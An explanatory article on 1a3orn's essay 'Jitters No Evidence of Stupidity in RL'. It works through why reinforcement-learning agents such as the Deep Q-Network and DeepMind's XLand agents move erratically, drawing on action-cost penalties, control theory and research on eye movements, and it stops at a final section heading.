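# 1a3orn's "Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL": what erratic movement says about an agent's ability

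## The post and the videos that prompted it

"Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL" is an essay that the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted in 2021 on the online forum LessWrong. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a way of training a computer system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. Many of the resulting systems alternate quickly between actions, so that later ones appear to undo earlier ones, and on video this can look like a tremor. 1a3orn argues that this jitter is a poor reason to think a system is unintelligent.

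After watching a video of a reinforcement-learning system in action, 1a3orn tended to think the system less intelligent than before, and other people seemed to react the same way. 1a3orn came to think this reaction was a bias, and wrote the essay partly to invite correction if that was wrong. The essay dates from the second half of 2021, since one of its two examples is work that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced on 27 July of that year.

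1a3orn writes about machine learning and AI policy. Other pieces include *EfficientZero*, which explains a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play on each, and *Propaganda or Science*, which checks the biological-risk citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models.

### Reinforcement learning, on the example of Breakout

The essay's first example is Breakout, an old Atari video game. The player slides a paddle along one edge of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks on the opposite side. The player earns points for hitting bricks and loses a life for missing the ball. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) describes the version that researchers use as a testbed, in which the game ends when the player has lost five lives, cleared the bricks or reached 864 points.

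The agent is the trained system that plays the game. The game is divided into time steps. At each one, the agent receives the current screen image and picks one action from a short fixed list: move left, move right, launch the ball, or do nothing. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action or into probabilities of actions. The reward at a time step is the change in the score, so it is zero at most steps and positive when the ball breaks a brick. The return is the total reward in an episode, here one game, and is the usual measure of how well an agent does.

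During training, researchers commonly give later rewards a little less weight than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return from time step t onwards is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

so that a brick destroyed ten steps from now counts γ¹⁰ times as much as one destroyed at once.

The action value of a move is the return an agent can expect if it makes that move now and follows its policy afterwards. If the ball is dropping towards the left edge and the paddle is in the middle, moving left has a high action value and moving right has a low one, because moving right probably loses the ball and all the bricks it would have gone on to hit. Action values depend on the situation as well as the move, so the order may be reversed a moment later, when the ball is somewhere else.

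### The Deep Q-Network and its paddle

The agent in the essay's first example works by estimating action values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name Deep Q-Network, Q being the customary symbol for an action value. The network takes in the last four frames that the agent has seen and puts out one number for each available action. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. If s is the present situation, a the action, r the reward that follows and s′ the next situation, then under the best possible play

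Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. In words, a move is worth what it brings immediately plus the discounted worth of the best move after it. The training procedure stores past play, draws samples from it at random, and adjusts the network so that the left side of the equation comes closer to the right. When it plays, the agent simply takes the action with the highest estimate.

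The game runs at 60 frames a second. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. The paddle can therefore change direction many times while the ball travels up to the bricks and back.

According to 1a3orn, the videos show the paddle moving erratically back and forth while the ball is nowhere near it, even after a good deal of training. 1a3orn quotes one viewer who found it obvious that such jerky movements could not be optimal even in principle, and admits to having once had the same impression.

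Despite its twitching paddle, the agent scored well at Breakout. In the 2013 paper it averaged 168 points, and its best game brought 225. An expert human player's median score was 31 after around two hours of practice, and a policy that picked actions at random got 1.2. Two years later the same group published a fuller version of the work in the journal *Nature*. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) compared an improved agent with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. *Nature DQN*, a summary of that paper, gives the Breakout result as 401.2 for the agent and 31.8 for the tester. 1a3orn refers only to "the original" Deep Q-Network paper, which could mean either publication, but in both the agent far outscored the human, with about five times the human's score in the earlier one and more than twelve times in the later.

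*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reproduced the result with independently written code. Its agent averaged 339.3 points at Breakout, though its scores varied widely from game to game.

The agent also learned a fairly subtle plan. It digs a tunnel through one side of the wall and sends the ball up behind it, where the ball destroys many bricks without further help from the paddle. The 2015 paper calls this the optimal strategy, and an accompanying video shows the agent's progress at the game over the course of training. So the same network that cannot hold the paddle still learned a strategy whose benefit comes many time steps later.

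Breakout, however, was among the agent's best games. The agent reached at least three quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, and it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of planned moves. The researchers also made the agent take a random action 5% of the time during the tests. At 15 decisions a second, this comes to roughly three random actions every four seconds. A video recorded under the same settings would therefore contain some twitches that didn't come from the agent's own estimates, but too few to explain a paddle in constant motion.

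### The XLand agents

1a3orn's second example, new when the essay appeared, came from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021). They wanted to get beyond agents that master a single game and fail at anything else. They built XLand, a simulated 3D space of ramps, platforms and movable objects where up to three players each pursue their own goals. Each player has a first-person view, can carry objects, and has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three.

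A computer program generates the games. Each goal combines simple relations, such as being near something, holding it, standing on a floor of a certain colour or seeing an opponent. For example, a goal might be "Hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player receives a reward of 1 at each time step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise, so its undiscounted return is the number of time steps in which its goal held. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes in real time, so the agent takes seven or eight actions a second. It draws each action at random from the probabilities that its policy assigns.

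The training was very large for its time. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the fifth and last generation trained for 200 billion time steps on 3.4 million distinct tasks. A task was a game set in a particular world with particular co-players, and the tasks covered about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The system adjusted the selection of tasks as the agent improved, to keep them neither too easy nor too hard.

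The researchers then tested the agents on tasks kept out of training. The agents scored in every computer-generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a human, though a single time step of reward was enough to count as scoring. They also did well at hand-designed games they had not practised, including hide and seek and capture the flag. After another 100 million time steps of training on one new task, which took about half an hour of computing, they often improved drastically, while agents trained from scratch often failed to learn the task at all.

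The agents' failures are as instructive. In one hand-made test, the agent had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm. It fell in and stayed there. Training had included no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents behaved as if they could not get trapped. The agents built a single ramp in some tasks, but failed when they needed several to climb from floor to floor. In another test, the agent had to get a co-player onto a certain floor. The co-player's goal was to stay near the agent, so the agent only needed to walk there. It never discovered that the co-player would follow, because it did not experiment with the co-player's behaviour.

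1a3orn writes that the movement of the agents in DeepMind's show reel often looks erratic, and that people on LessWrong sometimes alluded to this as evidence against the agents' intelligence. 1a3orn doesn't identify the comments, but one that fits came from a reader who had skimmed the paper and watched the video. To this reader, the agent seemed on some tasks to be trying "vaguely relevant things at random" until it reached the goal. The reader concluded that the agent could recognise success but was less able to plan for it, and found this less impressive than thinking ahead.

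DeepMind had described much the same behaviour more kindly, as experimentation. The agents keep changing the state of the world until they reach one that brings reward, and then stop. Another LessWrong reader found this the most impressive part, because an agent has to apply the method to the right objects, use it only when it has no better idea, and stop once something works. The disagreement was about how much credit trial and error deserves, and not quite about jitter. Pushing one block after another until something happens is a strategy that takes many seconds, while jitter happens within fractions of a second. A viewer of a short video can easily confuse the two, but an agent might show either without the other.

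### The argument, premise by premise

1a3orn's reply to such viewers does not depend on the details of either agent. Its core comes down to five premises.

1. People judge erratic movement by what they know of animals, among which constant trembling or thrashing is generally a sign of sickness, injury or madness.
2. This works for animals because movement costs them something: they must make good the energy they spend, and violent movement can hurt them.
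3. Reinforcement-learning agents usually bear neither cost.
4. Rest is not special for these agents, because "do nothing" is one action on the list like any other.
5. Training therefore puts no strong pressure on an agent to stop jittering, even if it becomes very good at its task.

The conclusion is that an observer should not think an agent less intelligent because it jitters.

1a3orn claims only that jitter is not evidence of stupidity, though a jittery agent may well be a bad one. The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion strictly requires the unstated assumption that jitter is about as common among capable agents as among poor ones. Readers challenged this assumption when they objected that jitter can be a symptom of poor learning.

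1a3orn also makes a bolder claim, marked as speculative, that jittering may sometimes be the best policy for an agent that loses nothing by moving. The core argument does not depend on this claim, since its five premises require only that jitter does the agent little harm. This division fits the confidence note at the head of the essay, "Pretty sure about core, not about edges".

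## Movement that costs an agent nothing

1a3orn's premises about animals rest on evolution. An animal that wastes energy or injures itself is less likely to reproduce, so healthy animals make few pointless movements and seldom tremble for long. This holds for so many species that people confidently apply it to anything that moves.

Research on locomotion supports the part about energy. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, point out that locomotion takes a significant share of an animal's energy budget, so evolution should favour economical ways of moving. They cite a classic study that used energy consumption to explain why horses change gait as they speed up. The rule about trembling has exceptions, such as a healthy animal shivering in the cold, where the heat produced is worth the energy.

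A game-playing agent usually faces no comparable penalty for moving. In Breakout only the score counts, so a paddle that crosses the screen ten times between two hits does as well as one that waits in the right place. Human players' hands get tired, and *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) counts physical fatigue among the biological constraints that shape how people play. The paper also notes that AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes reached 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute without a limit, while human players manage at most 600. Its developers capped the rate to make the comparison with humans fair.

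The rules of a game can still make movement harmful. A character that fidgets on a narrow ledge, for example, may fall off and lose a life. Whether movement is harmless therefore depends on the situation as well as on the agent. In Breakout, it is harmless mainly while the ball is far away.

### "Do nothing" as one code among fifteen

1a3orn's premise about rest is that the way an agent's actions are represented does not set doing nothing apart from moving. The essay's example is ProcGen, a set of sixteen games from OpenAI. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how a program generates the games' levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. At each time step the agent picks one of fifteen actions. Each action is usually represented as a one-hot code, a list of fifteen numbers in which one is 1 and the others are 0. Moving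 right might be [1, 0, 0, …], jumping [0, 1, 0, …] and doing nothing [0, 0, 1, …]. Any two of these codes differ in exactly two places, so the code for doing nothing does not mark it as the absence of action. Mnih and colleagues likewise gave the Deep Q-Network the number of actions in each game but no information about what they did.

When a person presses no button, they rest their hands and get time to think about what to do next. Most reinforcement-learning agents get neither benefit. Their network does the same amount of computation at every time step, whichever action it outputs, so pausing gives them no extra thinking time.

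1a3orn goes further and writes that these agents have no way to tell rest from movement, which is too strong. An agent learns from the consequences of its actions, and a good Breakout agent has to learn that the paddle stays where it is when the agent does nothing, because this matters when the paddle is already under the ball. But the agent has no reason to prefer staying still when the paddle's position makes no difference.

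*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment suggesting that a network has to learn about doing nothing just as it learns about any other action. The researchers built a simple maze of corridors in which they could calculate the true action values. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. They then added copies of the do-nothing action, for a total of ten or twenty actions. With the original five actions, a conventional network learned the values about as fast as their new design, which estimates the value of the situation separately from the differences between actions. With the added copies, the conventional network fell behind, and it did not automatically treat the copies as the same action.

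ProcGen also has duplicate actions. According to *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), some ProcGen games need fewer than fifteen actions and may fill the spare codes with actions that do nothing. An agent that chose among all fifteen codes with equal probability would often stand still in those games simply because many of the codes do nothing.

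1a3orn expects the argument to carry over to continuous actions, where the agent sets a quantity such as the force at a joint, say between −1 and 1. Zero is at least a recognisable point on this scale, but it need not mean rest, since a standing robot that applies no force collapses. A more serious difficulty is that some standard tasks penalise effort. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) classifies eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used collection of simulated bodies. Six reward only the state of the body. The other two, swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a humanoid, also deduct an energy-type penalty, which in its standard form grows with the square of the force. In the pole task, the trained agent pushed at full force to get the pole upright and then used almost none to balance it. An observer therefore has to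 check whether a task's reward penalises effort.

### A worked example

Suppose the ball in Breakout is far away, and moving left, moving right and staying put all have a true action value of 5.00. Having two or more actions with the same true value is called indifference. The agent's estimates of these values are off by up to 0.01, and the errors vary from frame to frame. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

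| Frame | Left | Right | Stay | Choice | Choice if each move costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.006 | 4.998 | 5.001 | left | stay |
| 2 | 4.995 | 5.008 | 5.002 | right | stay |
| 3 | 5.003 | 4.992 | 5.009 | stay | stay |
| 4 | 5.007 | 5.001 | 4.994 | left | stay |

The paddle twitches, although no estimate is off by more than 0.2% and no choice loses any reward. If every move carried an action cost, a deduction from the reward, of 0.05, moving left or right would truly be worth 4.95, and the estimates for those moves would never exceed 4.96. The estimate for staying would never fall below 4.99, so the agent would always stay. In general, an action cost stops the twitching if it is more than twice the largest error.

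When the ball comes close, the values of the actions differ more. Suppose moving left is still worth 5.00, while moving right or staying loses the ball and is worth 4.00. Errors of 0.01 are too small to change which action looks best, so the agent moves left with or without a penalty for moving. The same agent can therefore move erratically when its choice of action doesn't matter and still choose reliably when it does.

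The Deep Q-Network's estimates show this pattern in Pong, a table-tennis game. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, all actions are worth about 0.7 while the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. A little later, moving up keeps its high value, but moving down has dropped to −0.9 because it would lose the point. Wang and colleagues give figures for a trained agent in Seaquest, a submarine game. The best action beat the second best by only about 0.04 on average, while the situations were worth about 15. They note that small amounts of noise can then reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. *POISE* (2026) gives a formula for a similar effect with continuous actions. The same change in the slope of the action values moves the preferred action much further where the values are nearly flat than where they have a sharp peak.

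The argument explains why training does not remove jitter when movement carries no penalty, but it does not explain what causes the jitter. If the agent overrated "left" by 0.01 in every frame, the paddle would slide to the left wall and stay there without jittering. Jitter requires something that varies from moment to moment, which in the example is the error in the agent's estimates. The main dispute about the essay is whether such unstable estimates are a sign of poor learning. Another cause of jitter is much easier to identify because researchers add it deliberately.

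### Deliberate randomness

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. The Deep Q-Network therefore acted entirely at random when training began. The share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there for the rest of training. In tests, the researchers kept 5% of actions random to reduce the risk that the agent would just repeat a memorised sequence.

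Those few random actions account for little of the paddle's twitching, especially since Breakout has only four actions, so a quarter of the random choices match what the agent would have done anyway. A video recorded during training would contain at least twice as many random actions.

Evaluations usually keep a small rate of random actions or none, depending on the benchmark, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used 0.1% random actions for its more recent Atari agents and 5% only for the one that followed the original settings. At 0.1%, a random action occurs about once a minute.

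Agents with a probabilistic policy can produce far more jitter. The XLand agents, for instance, draw every action from a set of probabilities. A Breakout agent of this type might give left, right and stay a probability of one third each while the ball is far away. At 15 decisions a second, it would change its action ten times a second on average, without any estimation error. If the ball came near and the agent put 98% on one action, the rate would fall to about one change every 1.7 seconds.

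Some training methods reward this variety. Soft Actor-Critic, one of the methods that Seyde and colleagues tested, adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions. With a bonus of weight α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is its action value. Three equally good actions then get one third each. If each move carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent stays put 99% of the time with α = 0.01, but only 45% of the time with α = 0.1.

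Researchers can switch this randomness off after training by always using the most probable action or, for continuous actions, the average one. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this when they measured how smoothly their simulated robots moved. Agents from standard training methods still oscillated, so random sampling cannot be the whole explanation. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) argue that random variation during training produces rapid control signals, some of which happen to earn high rewards, and that training then fits the policy to those signals, so the jitter remains after the randomness is removed.

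### The prediction about costly movement

If jitter persists because it doesn't reduce an agent's reward, it should disappear in situations where it would. A reader of the essay drew this conclusion and asked whether it matched the literature, giving as examples a penalty that pushes the agent to be quick and a narrow space where jittering could cause a fatal fall.

1a3orn agreed that the prediction follows and thought it was generally true of the videos that came to mind. The Breakout paddle seemed to move much more smoothly when the ball was near, as did DeepMind's agents when another player chased them in a game of tag. 1a3orn also vaguely remembered agents that moved less jerkily after training with penalties for energy use, but could not recall the source and knew of no systematic study.

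An experiment by Fu and colleagues from the same year is close to what 1a3orn half remembered. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a set speed, then transferred the policy to a real one. The reward combined a term for moving straight ahead at the target speed, a bonus for staying upright, and a deduction for energy use. They estimated energy use at each time step by multiplying the torque of each of the twelve motors by the speed of its joint and adding up the results.

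With the energy term, the robot walked at 0.375 metres a second, trotted at 0.9 and bounded at 1.5, although nobody had programmed these gaits. Large torques, fast joint movements and abrupt changes in torque also declined during training, without separate penalties for them. When the researchers left the energy term out, every policy tapped the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and can burn out a real robot's motors.

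This matches the prediction, but the experiment does not show that the tapping was harmless. One of the tapping robots fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. The energy term was also not enough to produce good movement. On flat ground instead of the slightly uneven terrain of the main experiment, all ten training runs ended in unnatural and unstable gaits.

Games provide a better test of whether jitter matters to performance. Ho and colleagues noticed that an agent in Banana Collector, a 3D game about gathering fruit, scored well but kept shaking and spinning. They penalized both behaviors and trained agents to minimize the penalty while keeping the return above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best return an agent reaches without the penalty. In Banana Collector and in games from another 3D collection, the agents shook and spun much less at the same level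 of performance. They outscored human players while shaking less than the humans, though they spun slightly more.

One of 1a3orn's readers asked whether a small energy penalty would make most agents look less stupid without making them less effective. In these games it did, so most of the shaking had contributed little to the score. But the agent still needed a minimum of shaking to collect bananas effectively.

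These comparisons are between agents trained under different rewards, so they don't show whether a single agent jitters less at critical moments, as 1a3orn remembered from Breakout and tag. The Pong values make that plausible, but they come from a few moments in one game.

### Action costs in robotics

Jitter is bad for robots, much as it is for animals, because it wears out their parts, uses energy and puts the hardware at risk. Success in simulation can be misleading. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, an agent trained with a standard method moved a simulated robot arm to within five centimetres of its target 88.5% of the time, despite strong oscillation, but succeeded only 2.8% of the time on the physical arm. Other differences between simulation and reality may have contributed to the drop.

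Xie and colleagues call penalizing changes of action the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots that learn in simulation, and cite examples from 2019 to 2025. This penalty works differently from one on energy use. In the Breakout example, a penalty on every move makes the paddle stay put. A penalty only on changing action would also let it keep sliding left, because repeating the last action isn't penalized. The agent needs to know its previous action to learn this, so Seyde and colleagues added that action to its observations when they tried such a penalty.

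These penalties are hard to set. The rest of the reward can outweigh a small penalty, while a large one can prevent movements that the task requires. In Xie and colleagues' work, a simulated character with a large penalty failed to do a backflip. Seyde and colleagues found that penalties made a simulated four-legged robot move more gently and smoothly, but could lower its performance on the original task.

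The problem is worst when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives no reward until it achieves something difficult. Until then, it receives only the penalty for moving, so the best it can do is keep still. This happened in Seyde and colleagues' experiments with a pole on a cart and a walking figure. Agents that could choose gentle actions learned to avoid the penalty and ended with a return of zero. Agents restricted to full force in one direction or the other solved the same tasks, because they received the same penalty whatever they did and so kept exploring. Ho and colleagues' method guards against this problem by keeping the penalty small until the agent's return approaches the threshold.

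Ahn and colleagues mention earlier studies reporting that penalties on changes of action can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, which contradicts the prediction. The agents in Seyde and colleagues' experiments failed by doing too little instead. Both results concern what agents learn in training, whereas the worked example assumes an agent that has already learned its action values almost perfectly. A penalty makes steady movement the better policy, but the agent still has to learn it.

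## When rapid switching is the best policy

1a3orn's more speculative claim is that jittering may sometimes be the best thing an agent can do.

Trying and thinking both take energy, so people weigh one against the other. When a battery doesn't fit, 1a3orn wiggles it around, and when a pill bottle won't open, 1a3orn tries different twists and pressures, thinking carefully only when no easy attempt has a reasonable chance of working. 1a3orn argues that most reinforcement-learning agents can't make this trade-off, because their computation per step is fixed and trying takes no extra effort. When the situation doesn't dictate a particular action, it may therefore be best for an agent to try many, which exposes it to a "greater surface area of possible reward".

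Rapid switching works only if the attempts differ and one of them might succeed. If a battery fits in just one of 20 equally likely positions, trying them in turn takes 10.5 attempts on average, while picking one at random each time takes 20. Alternating between the same two positions has a 90% chance of never working.

The Breakout paddle gets no such benefit from twitching. While the ball is far away, the paddle has no reward to find, so its movement is merely harmless. The XLand agents, which moved objects around until something brought reward, fit 1a3orn's reasoning much better. But useful trial and error is still a weaker case than one where any steadier policy would earn less reward.

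People also make moves that they then undo, for roughly the reason 1a3orn gives. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together. A player may move a shape to the left and straight back, which leaves the board unchanged but may teach the player something worth more than the lost time. A player can also turn a shape on the screen instead of turning it mentally, which is slower.

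In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh followed two beginners through about 20 hours of Tetris each. One rotated 4% of shapes unnecessarily as a beginner and 7% as an expert. These rotations came early, before the player had usually settled on an orientation, which suggests they helped with the decision. However, later work with players across a wide range of skill found that such moves become rarer with expertise. Backtracking can therefore be useful, but it is not a reliable sign of skill.

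### The best action under three costs

One of 1a3orn's readers pointed out that control engineers already have a term, bang-bang control, for switching between the extreme settings and using nothing in between. It is often optimal. Seyde and colleagues explain why, using a system whose state s changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a.

Here a is the action, such as a force between −1 and 1, f(s) is how the state would change without it, and g(s) is how strongly the action affects the state. The aim is to maximise the total over time of

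r(s) − c(a),

the reward for the state minus the action cost.

A standard theorem, Pontryagin's maximum principle, turns this into a condition on each moment. Let p be the future reward that a small change in the state would add. The switching term σ = p·g(s) is then the value of each unit of force. The best policy must always choose the action that maximises

σa − c(a).

If there is no penalty for using force, this is just σa, a straight line whose highest point is at one end. The best action is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative. When σ is zero, every action satisfies the principle equally well, much as in Breakout when the ball is far away.

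If the penalty is |a|, the size of the force, each unit of force adds 1 to it. The best action is to push as hard as possible if σ is above 1 or below −1, and 0 if σ is between them. If σ is exactly 1 or −1, the best action is again undetermined.

If the penalty is a², each additional bit of force adds a larger penalty than the last. The best action is a = σ/2, where the slope σ − 2a is zero, capped at the limits of −1 and 1.

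| Switching term σ | Free force | Cost equal to force | Cost equal to force squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ moves from −0.4 to 0.4, an agent with no penalty on its actions switches from full reverse to full forward, while an agent with a quadratic penalty only switches from gentle reverse to gentle forward.

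The best policy can use only extreme actions and still switch rarely. Suppose a cart must travel to a mark and stop there as quickly as possible. The best policy is to push at full force for half the distance and brake at full force for the rest, switching only once. Using half the force would take 41% longer.

### Chattering

In some problems the best control switches rapidly. *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025) describes a classic one, the Fuller problem, where the quantity to minimise is the square of the distance from a target, added up over time. In effect, a cart with limited force is penalised for being away from the target but not for its speed. The best control pushes the cart back and forth at full force, with a smaller overshoot each time, and switches infinitely often in the finite time before the cart comes to rest. Engineers call this chattering. The solution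 is unique, so every steadier control does worse.

The advantage of rapid switching can be very small. In an example from *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024), the chattering solution reached its goal in 12.6645 units of time and a near-optimal alternative in 12.6667, a difference of less than 0.02%. A small penalty on actions can easily outweigh such a gain. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) proposes a penalty on the control's total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of all its changes. Each switch between extremes adds the same amount, so infinitely many switches would make the penalty infinite.

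Reinforcement-learning agents act in separate time steps, so they can't switch infinitely often. Seyde and colleagues' simulations allow 40 to 100 actions a second. But an agent with only extreme settings may need to alternate quickly to produce an intermediate effect. If it pushes forwards 60% of the time and backwards 40%, the average force is 20% of full force, forwards. A heavy body that responds slowly will move almost as if that force were steady.

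### Agents with only extreme settings

Seyde and colleagues tested how much agents need the intermediate settings. They took four training methods that normally let an agent choose any force in the allowed range, and made a second version of each that allowed only the minimum or maximum for each joint. They then trained agents with both versions on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

The restricted agents mostly did as well as the unrestricted ones. The restriction hurt most clearly where the task penalised effort. A restricted agent could swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, but it kept using full force, and being penalised for it, when a slight push would have been enough. Soft Actor-Critic also did worse on the pole tasks in its restricted form, and so did DreamerV2, which learns from images, at spinning an object with a finger, but these two exceptions seem to have more to do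 with the training methods.

The unrestricted agents often chose extreme forces anyway. This might have resulted from how they explored during training, so the researchers also trained new agents to imitate an unrestricted one that had already learned its task. Imitators limited to the extremes did about as well as those with the full range, except at walking with a humanoid body, so the intermediate forces had contributed little in most tasks.

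An agent's use of extreme actions doesn't show that extremes are best. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leg model with 80 muscles to walk, with no penalty for effort. They varied only the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. A common version of the bonus measures randomness before the software limits each action to the allowed range. With that version, 71% of muscle commands lay within 5% of an extreme, and the average return was 13,829. Without a bonus, the share fell to 30% and the return rose to 16,011. Measuring randomness after applying the limits gave 19% and 15,539. Much of the use of extremes had come from a detail of the training method, and the agents that used them most had the lowest average return.

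*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), a newer method, starts with coarse actions and, during learning, adds finer ones only where the estimated action values suggest they would help.

These results are also weak evidence of how an agent looks on video. An agent that pushes forwards for 500 steps and then backwards for 500 uses the extremes as often as one that alternates at every step, but only the second would appear to tremble. A running robot may switch at full force in time with its stride, which is purposeful and can look that way.

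### Poor sight and lost signals

Two of 1a3orn's readers suggested other ways jitter could be useful. One thought the Breakout agent moved like a partially sighted person trying to make the paddle bigger, to compensate for not knowing exactly where the ball was. This reader had learned at a talk that the agent in the demonstration saw only every other frame. The other had seen players counter lag with something like jitter, sending many signals so that at least one gets through.

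A moving paddle covers only its own width when the ball arrives, so moving doesn't effectively make it bigger. If the ball is equally likely to land anywhere in a strip twice as wide as the paddle, the paddle catches it half the time whether it sweeps across the strip or stays still inside it. If the ball is more likely to land near the middle, waiting there is better. Sweeping would help only if the ball stayed at the paddle's height long enough for the paddle to reach it.

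Repeating a command protects against lost signals. If 30% of commands go missing, three attempts give a 97% chance that at least one arrives. This justifies sending the same command several times, but not alternating between opposite ones.

Seyde and colleagues tested trained agents with delayed, noisy, frozen and missing sensor readings. Agents limited to extreme forces performed about as well as the others. But the agents had not trained under these conditions, so the test can't show whether an agent would learn to jitter in response to them.

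Human eyes are a better example of movement that improves perception. They keep moving even when a person stares at one point. *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements* (Krauzlis, Goffart and Hafed, 2017) describes a slow drift, tiny jumps called microsaccades that occur several times a second, and a tremor of 40 to 100 cycles a second with an amplitude below 0.002 degrees. This is another exception to 1a3orn's rule about trembling. Patients with Parkinson's disease also have an eye tremor, but it is larger and slower, so a tremor's size and speed matter as well as its presence.

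The drift helps people see fine detail. When researchers move an image along with the eye to cancel the drift, people become much worse at judging the orientation of fine stripes, though not of coarse ones. Nghiem, Witten and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity* with a model of the retina, which they compared with the performance of 17 people identifying the orientation of a small letter E. Many retinal cells respond mainly to change, so their signals fade if the image stays still. But too much movement prevents the visual system from averaging out noise. In the model, a moderate amount of movement worked best.

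Lukyanova, Ameln and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-cone visual acuity can be achieved with less than 1 arcmin*, measured how little the eye has to move to see detail finer than the spacing between rows of its light-sensitive cells. With a flash of 3 milliseconds, in which the eye hardly moved, the finest detail seven people could make out was 1.07 times that spacing. After 80 milliseconds, when the image had moved across about two cells, it was 0.90 times the spacing, and after 600 milliseconds it was 0.75 times. Longer viewing also gives the eye more time to gather information, so movement may not account for the whole improvement.

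Researchers long took the drift for random jitter caused by imprecise muscle control, according to *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, but more recent work describes it as finely tuned. The benefits of the other movements are less clear. Microsaccades can bring a detail to the sharpest part of the retina, but they also briefly suppress vision. *The effects of fixational tremor on the retinal image* notes that the role of the tremor, the movement most like jitter, remains unclear.

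The drift helps because it moves the sensor. The Breakout agent sees the whole screen from a fixed viewpoint, so moving the paddle doesn't give it a better view of the ball. The XLand agents have a first-person view, so turning around could show them something new, and some of their restless movement might be a way of looking.

### Agents that choose how much to compute

1a3orn's argument about trying and thinking assumes that an agent can't choose how much to think. This is true of the Deep Q-Network, but not of some newer agents.

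In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) modified a Deep Q-Network to choose how long to repeat each action, from 5 to 40 frames. Each decision slightly reduces the agent's reward, to represent the computation required. Across 46 Atari games, the agent averaged 3.6 decisions a second, compared with 12 for the standard version, and it scored higher in 75% of the games. Repeating actions may also make learning easier, so the higher scores don't prove that rapid switching had been harmful.

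In Breakout, the agent decided more often once the ball had sped up considerably and the paddle had shrunk, and less often while the ball was stuck behind the bricks. In Pong, it tended to decide more often just before hitting the ball. It thus concentrated its decisions in moments when its choice mattered. But it controlled only how often it decided, since each decision used the same network and the same amount of computation.

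Language models that reason step by step can spend more computation on some problems than on others by writing a longer chain of reasoning before answering. An agent built on such a model can choose between trying something and thinking longer, much as a person can.

An agent with fixed computation per step can still gain thinking time by taking more steps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. One wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network carries information from one step to the next, so it can keep improving a plan while the agent moves. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, yet it often walked in a circle near the start without touching a box.

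The researchers could read the planned box movements from the network's internal activity. Plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before it started eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that a Sokoban agent improves its plan during forced waiting.

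The original agent had no option to do nothing, so it had to move to get more time to think. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. The Deep Q-Network can't gain thinking time this way, because it carries nothing from one decision to the next except the last four frames.

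## Whether jitter reveals poor learning

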